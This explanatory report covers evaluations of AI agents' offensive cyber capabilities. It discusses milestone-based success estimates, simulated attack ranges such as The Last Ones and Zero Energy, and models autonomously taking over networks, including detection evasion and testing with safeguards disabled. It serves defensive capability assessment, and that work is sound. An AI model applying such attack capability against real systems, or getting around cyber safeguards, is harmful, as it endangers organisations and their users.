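The product is so far off mainly because the first three scores measure how closely the model's lists and priorities matched the experts', not the probability of getting through each stage. An attack may need only one usable weakness, so a model can miss most of the experts' list and still get in. The complete system could also revise a faulty exploit or move on to another weakness. Before multiplying stage scores, an evaluator has to check that each one is the chance of getting through that stage.

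Yang and colleagues then replaced the model's early output with the experts' work. Supplying the experts' list of weaknesses raised the success rate of the complete attack from 31% to 50%. Adding their filtering raised it to 53%, and adding their attack decisions raised it to 67%. The exact figures are doubtful, because the paper also reports that the last version succeeded in all three runs on seven systems and in at least one run on the other five, which would be at least 72%. Either way, the agent did much better when experts had prepared its starting point.

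A high success rate from a state prepared by experts may be a poor guide to how well an agent would do if it had to reach that state by itself. The prepared state may be tidier than anything the agent would produce, with the useful facts already picked out. It may also leave out things the agent would have learned on the way, which would put the agent at a disadvantage.

### Estimating rare successes

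*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues, 2024) combines several methods for tasks that a model almost never completes. The researchers first ran the whole task repeatedly and counted successes. If there were none, they used the milestone method, in which they started the agent from a prepared state before each milestone, measured its success rate there and multiplied the rates.

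Testing each milestone separately gives a more precise estimate than running the whole task. Suppose a task has two milestones, each with a 5% success rate, so that the whole task succeeds in one run out of 400 on average. An evaluator who makes 100 complete runs has about a 78% chance of seeing no successes. With 100 attempts at each milestone, the evaluator will usually see a few successes at both, and the variance of the estimate for the whole task is about a tenth as large. The two methods use a similar amount of computing, since each milestone is only part of the task.

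When the agent couldn't pass a milestone, Phuong and colleagues used a method called expert best-of-N. The model proposes N possible next actions, and the evaluators rank them by how likely the model was to produce them. A human expert then goes down the list and picks the first action that looks likely to make progress. If the expert picks the i-th action, the method multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i + 1)) to account for the expert's help.

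As a last resort, evaluators can use the golden-path method. They take a complete solution written by a person and calculate the probability that the model would produce exactly those actions. This gives a lower bound on the model's chance of success. The estimate may be many orders of magnitude too low, because the model could succeed in countless other ways.

Højmark and colleagues tested the milestone and expert methods on ten tasks that models could complete often enough for the estimates to be checked. The tasks involved programming, logic and mathematics, but not hacking, and each had two to eight milestones. GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 made 100 complete runs of each task and 100 attempts at each milestone. For later milestones, the agent continued from one of its own earlier successes.

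The milestone method worked well when a complete run counted as a success only if the agent had submitted every intermediate answer correctly and in order. The measured success rate was outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval for only one task. When only the final answer counted, the method underestimated the success rate on all ten tasks, and for seven of them the measured rate was outside the interval. Two of the seven missed by less than two percentage points, which could be chance, but others were far off. Five of the tasks show the range:

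| Task | Measured success rate | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double a number repeatedly | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |
| Calculate with a Fibonacci number | 29% | 25% | 1.7% |
| Follow clues through a set of files | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Calculate quantities of a gas | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Change a program twice | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

Alternative routes explain most of the larger gaps. In the gas task, 91 of the 100 runs ended with the right answer, but only 58 also had the right intermediate answers in the right order. The milestone estimate of 56% is close to that 58% but leaves out the other 33 successful runs. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks whose steps depend heavily on one another, which favours the method. They expect larger errors on complex tasks, where more routes are possible.

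The program task shows how much the starting point can affect the estimate. The agent completed the task with the right intermediate answer in only 1 of 100 runs, and the milestone estimate was a tenth of that rate. Only seven attempts had passed the first milestone, and attempts at the second started from the poor programs those seven had produced. When the team started from a program written by a person instead, the estimate rose to 4.3%. One success in 100 runs is too few to tell which estimate was more accurate.

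The expert method underestimated the success rate on every task, usually by far more. Its formula can't give any step more than a 50% chance, even if every action the model proposed would have worked, so ten trivial steps would reduce the estimate to about 0.1%. This is why the method gave 0.4% for the doubling task, which the agent almost always completed. The estimates were too low even though Højmark and colleagues left out the runs that failed despite the expert's help, which should have raised the estimates.

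For a safety test, underestimating a model's capability is more dangerous than overestimating it. Both methods give steadier estimates than counting complete successes, but those estimates can still be wrong. Højmark and colleagues recommend borrowing methods that other fields use to study rare events. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) follows one such approach, importance sampling. It changes a model so that the rare event happens more often, then weights each result to correct for the change. The estimate can be badly wrong if the changed model seldom behaves in the ways that lead to the event in the original model.

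### What can a record of failures rule out?

Agents can also fail every attempt under the milestone method. On one of Phuong and colleagues' tasks, which had four milestones and wasn't about hacking, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unaided attempts at every milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used these results to calculate how many further attempts, each a single try at one milestone, an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%.

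An agent with an 8.8% chance of success at each milestone would fail forty times in a row only 2.5% of the time. At a confidence level of 97.5%, the record therefore rules out that all four milestones have rates above 8.8%. One milestone could have a higher rate if others had lower ones, but no combination that fits the record gives a larger product than four rates of 8.8%. That product, the chance of passing all four milestones in a row, is about one in 16,600.

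Under full reset, the agent needs four successes in a row. In B attempts, such a sequence can end at B − 3 points, so the chance of completing the task is at most B − 3 times the product. With 169 attempts, the chance is at most 166 in 16,600, or 1%. This bound counts some sequences that can't happen, and a computer-assisted proof shows that the chance stays at or below 1% for up to 185 attempts.

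If the agent keeps its progress, any four successes are enough, however many failures come between them. At 8.8% per attempt, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven. The same forty failures therefore support the 1% limit for only 10 attempts, compared with 169 or 185 under full reset.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a general bound for a task with k milestones in s segments, where a failure erases only the progress in the current segment. The chance of completing the task within B attempts is at most

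C(B − k + s, s) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

where C(a, b) is again the number of ways to choose b items from a. Full reset means one segment, and full retention means k segments.

The results under the two rules differ greatly for a persistent attacker. To show that an agent has at most a one in 10,000 chance of completing four milestones in a million attempts, an evaluator would need about 1,200 failures under full reset. If the agent keeps its progress, the evaluator would need about 16 million, which is impractical for most cyber tests. Intruders usually keep at least some of their progress, so an upper limit on their chance of success that assumes full reset will often be too low.

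These limits also assume that the agent cannot skip a milestone or find another route, and that its chance of passing a milestone never exceeds the rate in the prepared tests, whatever has happened before. The second assumption could fail if the agent learns from its failures, or if a shared cause makes all the steps succeed together. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example with two milestones and a hidden factor that makes every attempt succeed in some campaigns and fail in the others. If the factor is favourable in 10% of campaigns, each milestone has a 10% success rate when tested separately. Multiplying these rates gives a 1% chance of passing both in two attempts, but the real chance is 10%.

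The link between prepared tests and real use, which Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, is the hardest part to check. More failed attempts from the same prepared states would lower the calculated risk but give no evidence that those states resemble the ones an agent reaches by itself. To compare the two kinds of states, an evaluator needs complete runs that reach the later milestones, and an agent that fails at every milestone doesn't produce any.

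## What do simulated networks show that single challenges do not?

In a cyber range, evaluators can watch an agent attempt a whole attack on a simulated network. Nobody puts the agent in position for each step, so it has to work out which machine to attack next and keep track of what it has learned.

AISI built its range "The Last Ones" to imitate an attack on a company. The network has about 20 computers in four separate sections, and its weaknesses form a chain of 32 steps. The agent starts inside the network and must steal protected data from an internal database. To reach the data, it has to survey the network, exploit weak software, steal passwords and use them to move between machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to OpenAI, AISI used weaknesses common in real company systems, such as missing security updates, configuration mistakes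 and reused passwords.

AISI's other early range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical machinery. Part of the range consists of ordinary IT systems, and these were a serious obstacle for some models.

The agent works from a Linux machine with hacking tools and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, far more than a model can take in at once. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* explains that the scaffold therefore replaces older parts of the record with a summary written by the model. If the model leaves a useful password out of the summary, it may have to find that password again. The agent receives a signal when it completes the whole attack but not when it completes individual steps, so it can't use the scoring to check its progress.

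### Steps reached and attacks finished

Evaluators can report the average number of steps an agent completes or the share of its attempts that finish the attack. Agents with the same average can finish at very different rates. Suppose one agent always stops after step 16 of 32, while another completes all 32 steps in half of its attempts and no steps in the rest. Both average 16 steps, but only the second agent ever finishes the attack.

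Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had finished 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The seven unfinished attempts must therefore have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than the average of 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, which never finished. About four fifths of the difference between the two models' averages comes from the three finished attempts.

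The steps also differ in length, so the share of steps completed can overstate how much of the work a model has done. In its paper on the two ranges, AISI reports that the best attempt by any model up to February 2026 completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. AISI estimated that those 22 steps would take an expert roughly 6 of the 14 hours it then thought all 32 would need, or 43% of the time. By that estimate, an expert would need an average of about 16 minutes for each completed step and 48 minutes for each of the remaining ten.

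The average is still more useful for comparing models that never finish, since their completion rates are all zero. The completion rate is better evidence of whether a model can carry out a whole attack alone. Neither measures harm, since an intruder who never reaches the final database may already have stolen valuable passwords or files.

### How progress depends on the budget

AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, with budgets from 10 million to 100 million tokens. At 10 million tokens, the average on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. On Cooling Tower, the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no attempt got past the third.

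Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million increased progress by up to 59% and required no extra skill from the person running the model. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of steps.

Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million, so a tenfold increase in tokens added about six steps. If that trend continued, the model would need nearly 40 billion tokens per attempt to average all 32 steps. AISI gives a price of roughly $85 per 100 million tokens for this model, so one such attempt would cost over $30,000. Nobody has tested whether the trend holds that far, and a successful attack could cost much less because an attacker needs only one attempt to finish. Two months later, a newer model finished the range within 100 million tokens.

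Larger budgets have not always been so useful. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, older models' performance levelled off early as budgets grew because they lost track of their situation, failed to recover from mistakes and planned poorly. Models released since November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of the AISI tasks in the study only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. These were separate tasks, but keeping track of the situation, recovering from mistakes and planning matter even more on a range, where an agent can lose hours of progress by forgetting something.

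An agent may also stop improving for opposite reasons. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports that three of the five models it examined on The Last Ones were still making progress at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently because it couldn't get past the early part of the attack, and a later version of Mythos Preview after completing many steps.

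### What changed in spring 2026

AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, which are versions of the model saved at different points in its development. Their results are easy to confuse because both have the same name. The first finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and never completed Cooling Tower. AISI noted that it got stuck in the IT sections of Cooling Tower, so the result is little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment. By mid-May, AISI had reported that the newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

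The difference between 3 and 6 completions is weak evidence by itself. If both checkpoints had a 45% chance of finishing, two sets of ten attempts would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time. The success on Cooling Tower is further evidence of a real improvement. AISI concludes that a later version of the same model can noticeably change estimates of what the best models can do. A range result therefore needs to name the checkpoint as well as the model.

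Reported results for GPT-5.5 also differ. According to OpenAI's report on the model, it finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts during AISI's tests before release, but AISI later reported 3 of 10. Its score on expert-level CTFs is 66.7% in OpenAI's report and 71.4% in Digital Watch's account of AISI's results, although both give 52.4% for the older GPT-5.4. The most likely explanation is that AISI tested GPT-5.5 again, or tested a different version, between the reports.

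The range counts could have differed by chance, though, without any change in the model's ability. An agent with a 20% chance of finishing each attempt would finish exactly one of ten attempts 27% of the time, two 30% of the time and three 20% of the time. The counts therefore don't show that GPT-5.5 became three times as capable, or that it matched the first Mythos checkpoint exactly.

### The same models on puzzles and ranges

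Models that do better on expert-level CTFs also tend to get further on The Last Ones. The table combines AISI's April results for Mythos Preview with the figures that OpenAI published for its own models:

| Model | Expert-level CTF success rate | The Last Ones, attempts finished |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, before release | 66.7% | 1 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 73% | 3 of 10 |

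CTF scores therefore help show which model is more capable, but they are a poor guide to how often a model will complete the range. GPT-5.4 solved half of the expert-level challenges but never completed the range. GPT-5.5 solved every challenge below expert level, and the range relies mostly on common weaknesses that are unlikely to require expert skill individually. Much of the difficulty probably lies in finding the right weakness and connecting it to the next one. But one unusually hard step would have the same effect on the completion rate, so these figures don't show which explanation is correct.

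Ranges can also differ from one another as much as they differ from CTFs. OpenAI uses 15 scenarios on simulated networks, some of which need only a few linked actions. It counts a scenario as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 scenarios, GPT-5.4 passed 11 and GPT-5.5 passed 14 (93%). Because one success in 16 is enough, a model with GPT-5.5's pass rate could still finish The Last Ones only occasionally.

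### CyScenarioBench and the missing ability

GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, shows the clearest contrast between performance on separate tasks and on whole attacks. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, it scored 86% on network security tasks, 72% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 53% on avoiding detection, but it completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's private test of multi-stage attacks. It often found a plausible way in or recognised the right kind of weakness, but then failed to keep its reasoning consistent between stages or kept going on an assumption that had turned out to be wrong.

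To build these scenarios, Irregular studies real incidents and works out the decisions the attackers faced. It turns these decisions into attack trees, which are diagrams of the possible routes to a goal and what an attacker needs before each step. It then builds a new simulated organisation around each tree. Some contain simulated employees who respond to attempts to deceive them, and some contain recorded meetings in which someone mentions a password. The agent may have several routes, including ones that lead nowhere. Since the scenarios are new and unpublished, a model can't recall the answer from training.

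In late 2025, Irregular described three weaknesses that models showed in simulated networks. They couldn't follow one plan over thousands of actions, and tended to drift into tasks that didn't help reach the final goal. As their context filled up, they lost track of the network's layout and of what they had already tried. When a route was blocked, they often failed to recognise this and switch to another. Irregular found that models were good at writing the right command for a particular machine but poor at deciding which machine or question to work on next. A CTF rarely exposes this last problem, because its author has already made most of those decisions.

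OpenAI's later models have partly overcome the problem. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 solved 5 of 11 CyScenarioBench scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 9%. The table adds the separate-task scores from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* for two newer models:

| Model | Network tasks | Vulnerability tasks | Evasion tasks | Scenarios solved at least once | Average scenario success |
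|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 72% | 53% | None | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 92% | 54% | 7 of 11 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 91% | 56% | 7 of 11 | 28% |

The separate-task scores of GPT-5.3-Codex may not be exactly comparable with the others, because the newer scores cover only medium and hard tasks. GPT-5.5 solved two more scenarios than GPT-5.4. If each scenario had the same number of attempts, the average success rate on the scenarios that a model could solve at all also rose, from about 20% for GPT-5.4 to 41% for GPT-5.5. The average cost of a success fell by a factor of 2.7.

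The jump from no scenarios to five in about a month may look more sudden than it was, because GPT-5.3-Codex could have had a small chance of success on each attempt and still failed every time.

Reliability remained the main weakness of models up to and including GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular found that this model could chain steps within a scenario but did worse when a task required quick decisions or consistent reasoning over a long period. It still failed every attempt at four scenarios. GPT-6 Astra later averaged 59%, a large improvement on 28%, so the limits that Irregular described in 2025 have become much less of a barrier. Irregular now says in *Introducing SOLVE+* that models can chain separate tasks into full operations.

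### Eight ranges instead of one

The Last Ones is a single task, so even repeated attempts test a model on only one network. A model that happens to suit this network could do much worse on another. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests models more broadly, using eight ranges with 156 internal computers in total, which are published for other researchers to use. Only 43 of the computers are part of an attack route and the other 113 are decoys, so an agent has to decide which ones are worth investigating.

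The agent receives only the address of an entry point and has to break in before it can explore the internal network. AISI's ranges skip the break-in. When the agent takes over a machine, it leaves a marker file, and a program checks for the marker. Some targets require a marker in a protected folder, which proves that the agent gained full control. Each attempt ends after 500 actions or two hours.

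Liu and colleagues tested six combinations of model and scaffold three times on each range. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold reached an average of 31.7% of the targets. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code was second with 15.0%, although this excludes 12 attempts that ended because the model refused to continue. The other four systems scored between 5.7% and 13.0%. These scores measure the share of targets reached, not the share of ranges completed. GPT-5.5 took over nearly everything in some ranges and hardly got past the entry point in others.

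The paper labels these figures "Pass@3 (Avg.)", but they are ordinary averages over three attempts. GPT-5.5's actual pass@3 is 43.9%. In one range, the model failed to take over a machine using a ready-made exploit, even though it had the skill to write its own, which it did successfully in another attempt.

GPT-5.5 missed more than half of the targets even when hints spared it from discovering most of the weaknesses itself. Its average rose from 31.7% to 46.3% when the prompt listed specific weaknesses and other clues. The time limit may explain some of the misses, since its attempts without hints already took 85 minutes on average.

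The transcripts point to the same weaknesses that Irregular had described. Agents spent much of their effort on machines with nothing to exploit. In one case, they were meant to find a password in a company's internal wiki and use it to get into the code repository. They took over the wiki's server, which would have earned full marks in a CTF on breaking into the wiki, but they didn't search the wiki systematically, so they never found the password. Liu and colleagues gave the cases that no system had solved to PentestGPT-V2, an agent designed for security testing, and it failed in the same way.

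### What ranges add to the comparison of open and closed models

AISI's July 2026 comparison of open-weight and closed models used both separate tasks and simulated networks, called ranges. GLM-5.2 trailed by less on the separate tasks than on the ranges, and the difference was larger for DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro performed about as well on the separate tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, but did worse on the range The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months before V4-Pro and was not among the best cyber models of its time.

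AISI treats the range results as the weaker evidence, partly because this comparison includes only a few ranges but 70 separate tasks, so the peculiarities of one network have much more influence. Another reason is that the number of completed steps doesn't show why a model stopped. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It may have lacked a technical skill needed for the next step, in which case a small improvement could take the next version much further. Or it may have been unable to sustain a long plan, which would probably cause trouble on other networks too.

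The ranges still add information, because they show that V4-Pro is clearly worse than Opus 4.5 at working through a network alone. A defender who looked only at the separate tasks would think the two models were roughly equally useful to an attacker. AISI says that the results on its other ranges were broadly consistent, which makes it less likely that The Last Ones was simply a bad match for V4-Pro.

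Price complicates the comparison. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus attempt. The extra attempts would help greatly if V4-Pro failed by chance, but not at all if it always got stuck at the same step.

### Is a range just a longer puzzle?

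The builders of all these ranges included at least one route to the goal. One could object that a range is therefore only a long CTF, because the agent is looking for a solution someone prepared. A real network may have no such route, or only one that requires an undiscovered weakness, so an agent's completion rate on a range can't show how many real organisations it could attack.

Evaluators try to make simulated networks realistic partly by using attack routes from real ones. SpecterOps, a security company that sells ranges for testing AI, says in *Cyber Ranges for AI* that its scenarios use attack paths that have worked against actual clients. This is good evidence that such routes exist, but it doesn't show how common they are, because the company calls them its "greatest hits", meaning its most successful attacks.

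Another answer is to make the route harder to recognise. In AgentCyberRange, an agent has to find the useful machines among many more decoys, and in CyScenarioBench it has to choose between branches. A solution still exists, but the agent has to make decisions that a CTF leaves out. Liu and colleagues count the machines an agent takes over, so it also gets credit for reaching a target in a way the builders didn't plan. It might not get that credit if it were scored against a fixed list of steps.

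There is also some evidence that models can find chains of weaknesses that nobody planted. In an AISI experiment on using AI for defence, several leading models looked for security problems and found a configuration mistake that an attacker could exploit only by combining five independent steps. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. AISI compares the skills involved to those that its ranges test. The finding shows that at least one real system contained the kind of route that range builders create on purpose, though it does not show that the models could carry out the attack.

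The objection therefore correctly limits what can be concluded from the results, but a range is not equivalent to a puzzle. Completing a range shows that an agent can find and follow a long route if there is one. Zero Energy, AISI's range without a planted route, partly answers the objection, but failures on it are harder to interpret because there may be no way through the network. If a range has a known solution, the evaluator can tell that an agent that failed fell short.

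## How far do the results carry over to defended and real systems?

A company's network differs from a test network in ways that can make an attack harder or easier. The company may have strong security controls and staff who notice an intruder and respond. An attacker usually has to start from outside, and nobody has made sure that there is a way in. The network also has real users, old forgotten accounts, and sometimes thousands of computers.

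Together, published tests have removed most of these differences, but no single test has removed all of them. AISI's Zero Energy range has strong controls and no planted attack route. *PACEbench*, a 2025 benchmark by Liu, Huang and colleagues, puts firewalls in front of vulnerable web software. Lin, Jones and colleagues tested agents on a live university network in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025). ExploitBench, which CAISI and AISI have used, tests whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit.

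| Feature of a real network | Published test that includes it | A limit of that test |
|---|---|---|
| Strong security controls | Zero Energy | At least one important control was off |
| No planted route | Zero Energy | It is a single, small network |
| Break-in from outside | AgentCyberRange | The builders planned the attack routes |
| Real users and thousands of machines | The university network | The IT staff knew about the test |
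| Flaws in real software | ExploitBench | The model is told about the vulnerability |
| A security team that responds | None of these | |

Some researchers have tested attacking agents against AI defenders on simulated networks. The outcome depends on the defender's skill as well as the attacker's, so these tests can't show how an agent would do against a good human team.

### Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with three separately administered groups of Windows accounts and machines, for corporate work, management and research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive work. The machines sign or encrypt internal traffic, and endpoint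 protection software, which detects and blocks malicious activity, runs automatically.

The agent starts on a Linux machine connected to the network, but it has no account on that network. Its goal is to take control of the Windows systems in the research group. It proves it has done so by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password, which plays the same role as the flag in a CTF. The agent receives no guidance beyond this objective.

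| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Many headlines used those figures, although a typical run took almost three times as long. Some coverage also contrasted the five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it, so it doesn't show how fast human attackers would be.

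GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in a row are strong evidence about this network, because a model with a true success rate below 78% would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time. They are much weaker evidence about other networks. GPT-5.5's results differed greatly between the ranges in AgentCyberRange, and repeated runs on only one range would not have shown this.

GPT-5.6 Sol could already solve 7 of the 11 scenarios in CyScenarioBench but failed on Zero Energy, so the range was not easy even for a capable model. This makes the two successes more informative. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, so the best result on the range went from no successes to success in every completed run within a few months of releases. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, so the improvement may have been less abrupt than it appears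 in the table.

AISI was most struck by how the two Astra models succeeded. They designed experiments to test hypotheses about the hardened services and combined findings from different systems. When they lacked a suitable tool, they built one or repaired an existing one. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges, such as The Last Ones, which a model could finish without discovering anything new.

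Zero Energy's builders did not deliberately include an attack route, but it must have had at least one because it could be solved. Well-run companies can also have routes that nobody intended, although a test on one simulated company can't show how many do.

### What Zero Energy leaves out

A configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. They were supposed to break into machines on the outer edge of the network before they could reach the protected systems inside. The error let their own machine pass as one already inside, so they could skip this first stage, although they still had no account or password.

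The results are therefore evidence of what a model can do after someone has gained a foothold, but they provide little evidence about breaking in from outside. This limitation is less serious because The Last Ones also starts inside the network, and attackers have other ways to get a foothold, such as deceiving an employee. The next version of Zero Energy will have two starting points, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold, so that AISI can measure the two stages separately.

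The defences were also weaker than they could have been. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that isolates passwords and other secrets from the rest of the machine, because it didn't work well on simulated hardware. The goal was to recover a form of a password, so this feature might have blocked some of the routes, but no run had it switched on. The software updates dated from before September 2026, while AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to Constantin. A company that installs every update immediately would have been better protected, but many companies take longer, and the network was probably a fair imitation of theirs.

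The most important missing defence was a security team. Endpoint protection ran automatically, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or shut the intruder out. How much a team would have helped depends on how quickly it would have noticed the intruder. To illustrate with invented rates, if defenders had a 5% chance of catching an intruder in each hour of activity, the fastest run, at 5.3 hours, would escape them 76% of the time, a 15.4-hour attack 45% of the time, and a 42.6-hour attack 11% of the time. If the hourly chance were 20%, the 15.4-hour attack would escape only 3% of the time.

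GPT-6.2 Astra's greater speed could therefore matter more on a defended network than it did on the range, where both models always finished. But the calculation assumes that the agent would behave the same way if someone were watching. The models had not been told to avoid detection, and they lost nothing by setting off an alert. AISI's test doesn't show whether they could have avoided detection if that had been part of the task, or whether the extra care would have made them slower or less successful.

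Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks, and it has no real users and none of the clutter that builds up over years. All of its machines are on the company's own premises, which AISI calls unusual today because most organisations rely on cloud services for at least some of their logins and security tools. A larger and messier network would give an intruder more to search through but would probably also contain more mistakes to exploit, so it could be either harder or easier to attack. A security team that responded to the intrusion could only make the attack harder.

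AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. OpenAI told *The Guardian* that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the company then launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for higher-risk cybersecurity requests. The results apply to someone who gets around those safeguards or has approved access to a less restricted version. Defenders can also use them to see what to prepare for if another developer releases an equally capable model without such safeguards.

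AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide could improve them. This is right about ability, since the limits above don't change the fact that the models have shown they can do at least this much. But 100% is not a floor for their success rate against real companies, because a security team, the lack of an initial foothold or one more security control could lower it a great deal.

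The remaining result is still serious. Given only a goal and a position inside a network with good automated defences, two models reliably worked out on their own how to take control of its most protected part. In July, CAISI and AISI had limited their conclusion about Kimi K3 to small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems. The limit to weakly defended systems does not apply to the Astra models, although their results still cover only unmonitored systems.

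### An open model on hardened networks

One of these limits, the disabled safeguards, does not apply to the open-weight model in AISI's next published test. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) compared Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI's newest open-weight model, with Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic had released in June. AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled. It tested Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, and the model refused none of the tasks. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so its result measures a capability that attackers could already use.

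The two models attempted three new ranges. The first, Doing Life, simulates a small corporate network that follows baseline security guidance. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the network's defences include real-time antivirus software on every machine and that its builders had disabled the weaker login methods. Both models used the same scaffold and hacking tools, and neither had internet access.

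Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on the Doing Life range in 3 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Kimi K3.1 Pro also succeeded once on a harder version of Doing Life. Neither model completed Zero Energy, the third range.

A difference of one success in ten attempts is no reason to think that Kimi K3.1 Pro is better, but the models may not be equally good, since one could have twice the other's success rate and still produce these counts. The results do show that an open model can sometimes take over a network with ordinary good defences. All ten attempts were on one network, not on ten networks as a subheading in Faisal's article suggests, so the success rate is not the share of companies at risk.

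*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) gives the cost of each successful attack as about $42. If that is the price of a single successful run, and failed runs cost the same, an attacker would spend about $140 on average for each success on Doing Life. Both figures are small compared with the cost of hiring a skilled person for a day. A low success rate therefore protects a company only if failed attempts also hurt the attacker in some other way, for instance by alerting the defenders.

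AISI estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, and it concludes this gap has broadly held. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra by September. If the same gap applied to it, an open model that can solve Zero Energy would appear between January and April 2027. This estimate is uncertain because the gap varies by task type, and because the original research Zero Energy required may be harder to reproduce than the skills AISI measured before.

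### Tests on real software

A simulated network includes some real software, but its builders choose the versions and settings. Other tests focus on the software itself, such as ExploitBench, which gives a model a vulnerability and requires it to develop a complete exploit. CAISI and AISI used ExploitBench in their July assessment of Kimi K3. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall in that assessment, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading US models.

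Such a test uses real flaws rather than ones a puzzle author invented. But someone has already found the vulnerability, so the model doesn't have to. A real attacker would also have to find an organisation that runs the vulnerable software, reach it, and do something useful after getting in.

The ability to exploit known vulnerabilities matters most after a security update is released but before it is installed. Attackers can use the update to work out where the flaw was. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that major companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in the previous month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). An organisation that takes weeks to install updates is exposed to a growing number of flaws that capable models could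 learn to exploit.

ExploitBench gives models a vulnerability to start from, but OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra show that a model can also find its own, since it discovered two that were previously unknown. Two discoveries aren't enough to establish how often a model would succeed, which would depend on how much software it searched and how carefully other people had already searched it.

Irregular's FrontierCyber also tests models on real software and sorts its challenges into four tiers. The order of the tiers doesn't reliably match how hard the challenges are for models, so the highest tier a model reaches doesn't reliably show how strong a target it could attack. Irregular's assessment of GPT-6 Astra also covers whole attack workflows, but only in simulated organisations.

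PACEbench adds difficulties to real vulnerabilities one at a time. In its simplest scenario, the agent attacks a single machine with a known flaw. Another scenario mixes vulnerable machines with secure ones, so the agent has to find out which are vulnerable. In a third, the agent has to use one machine to reach the next. The last scenario puts a web application firewall, which filters out suspicious requests, between the agent and a vulnerable website.

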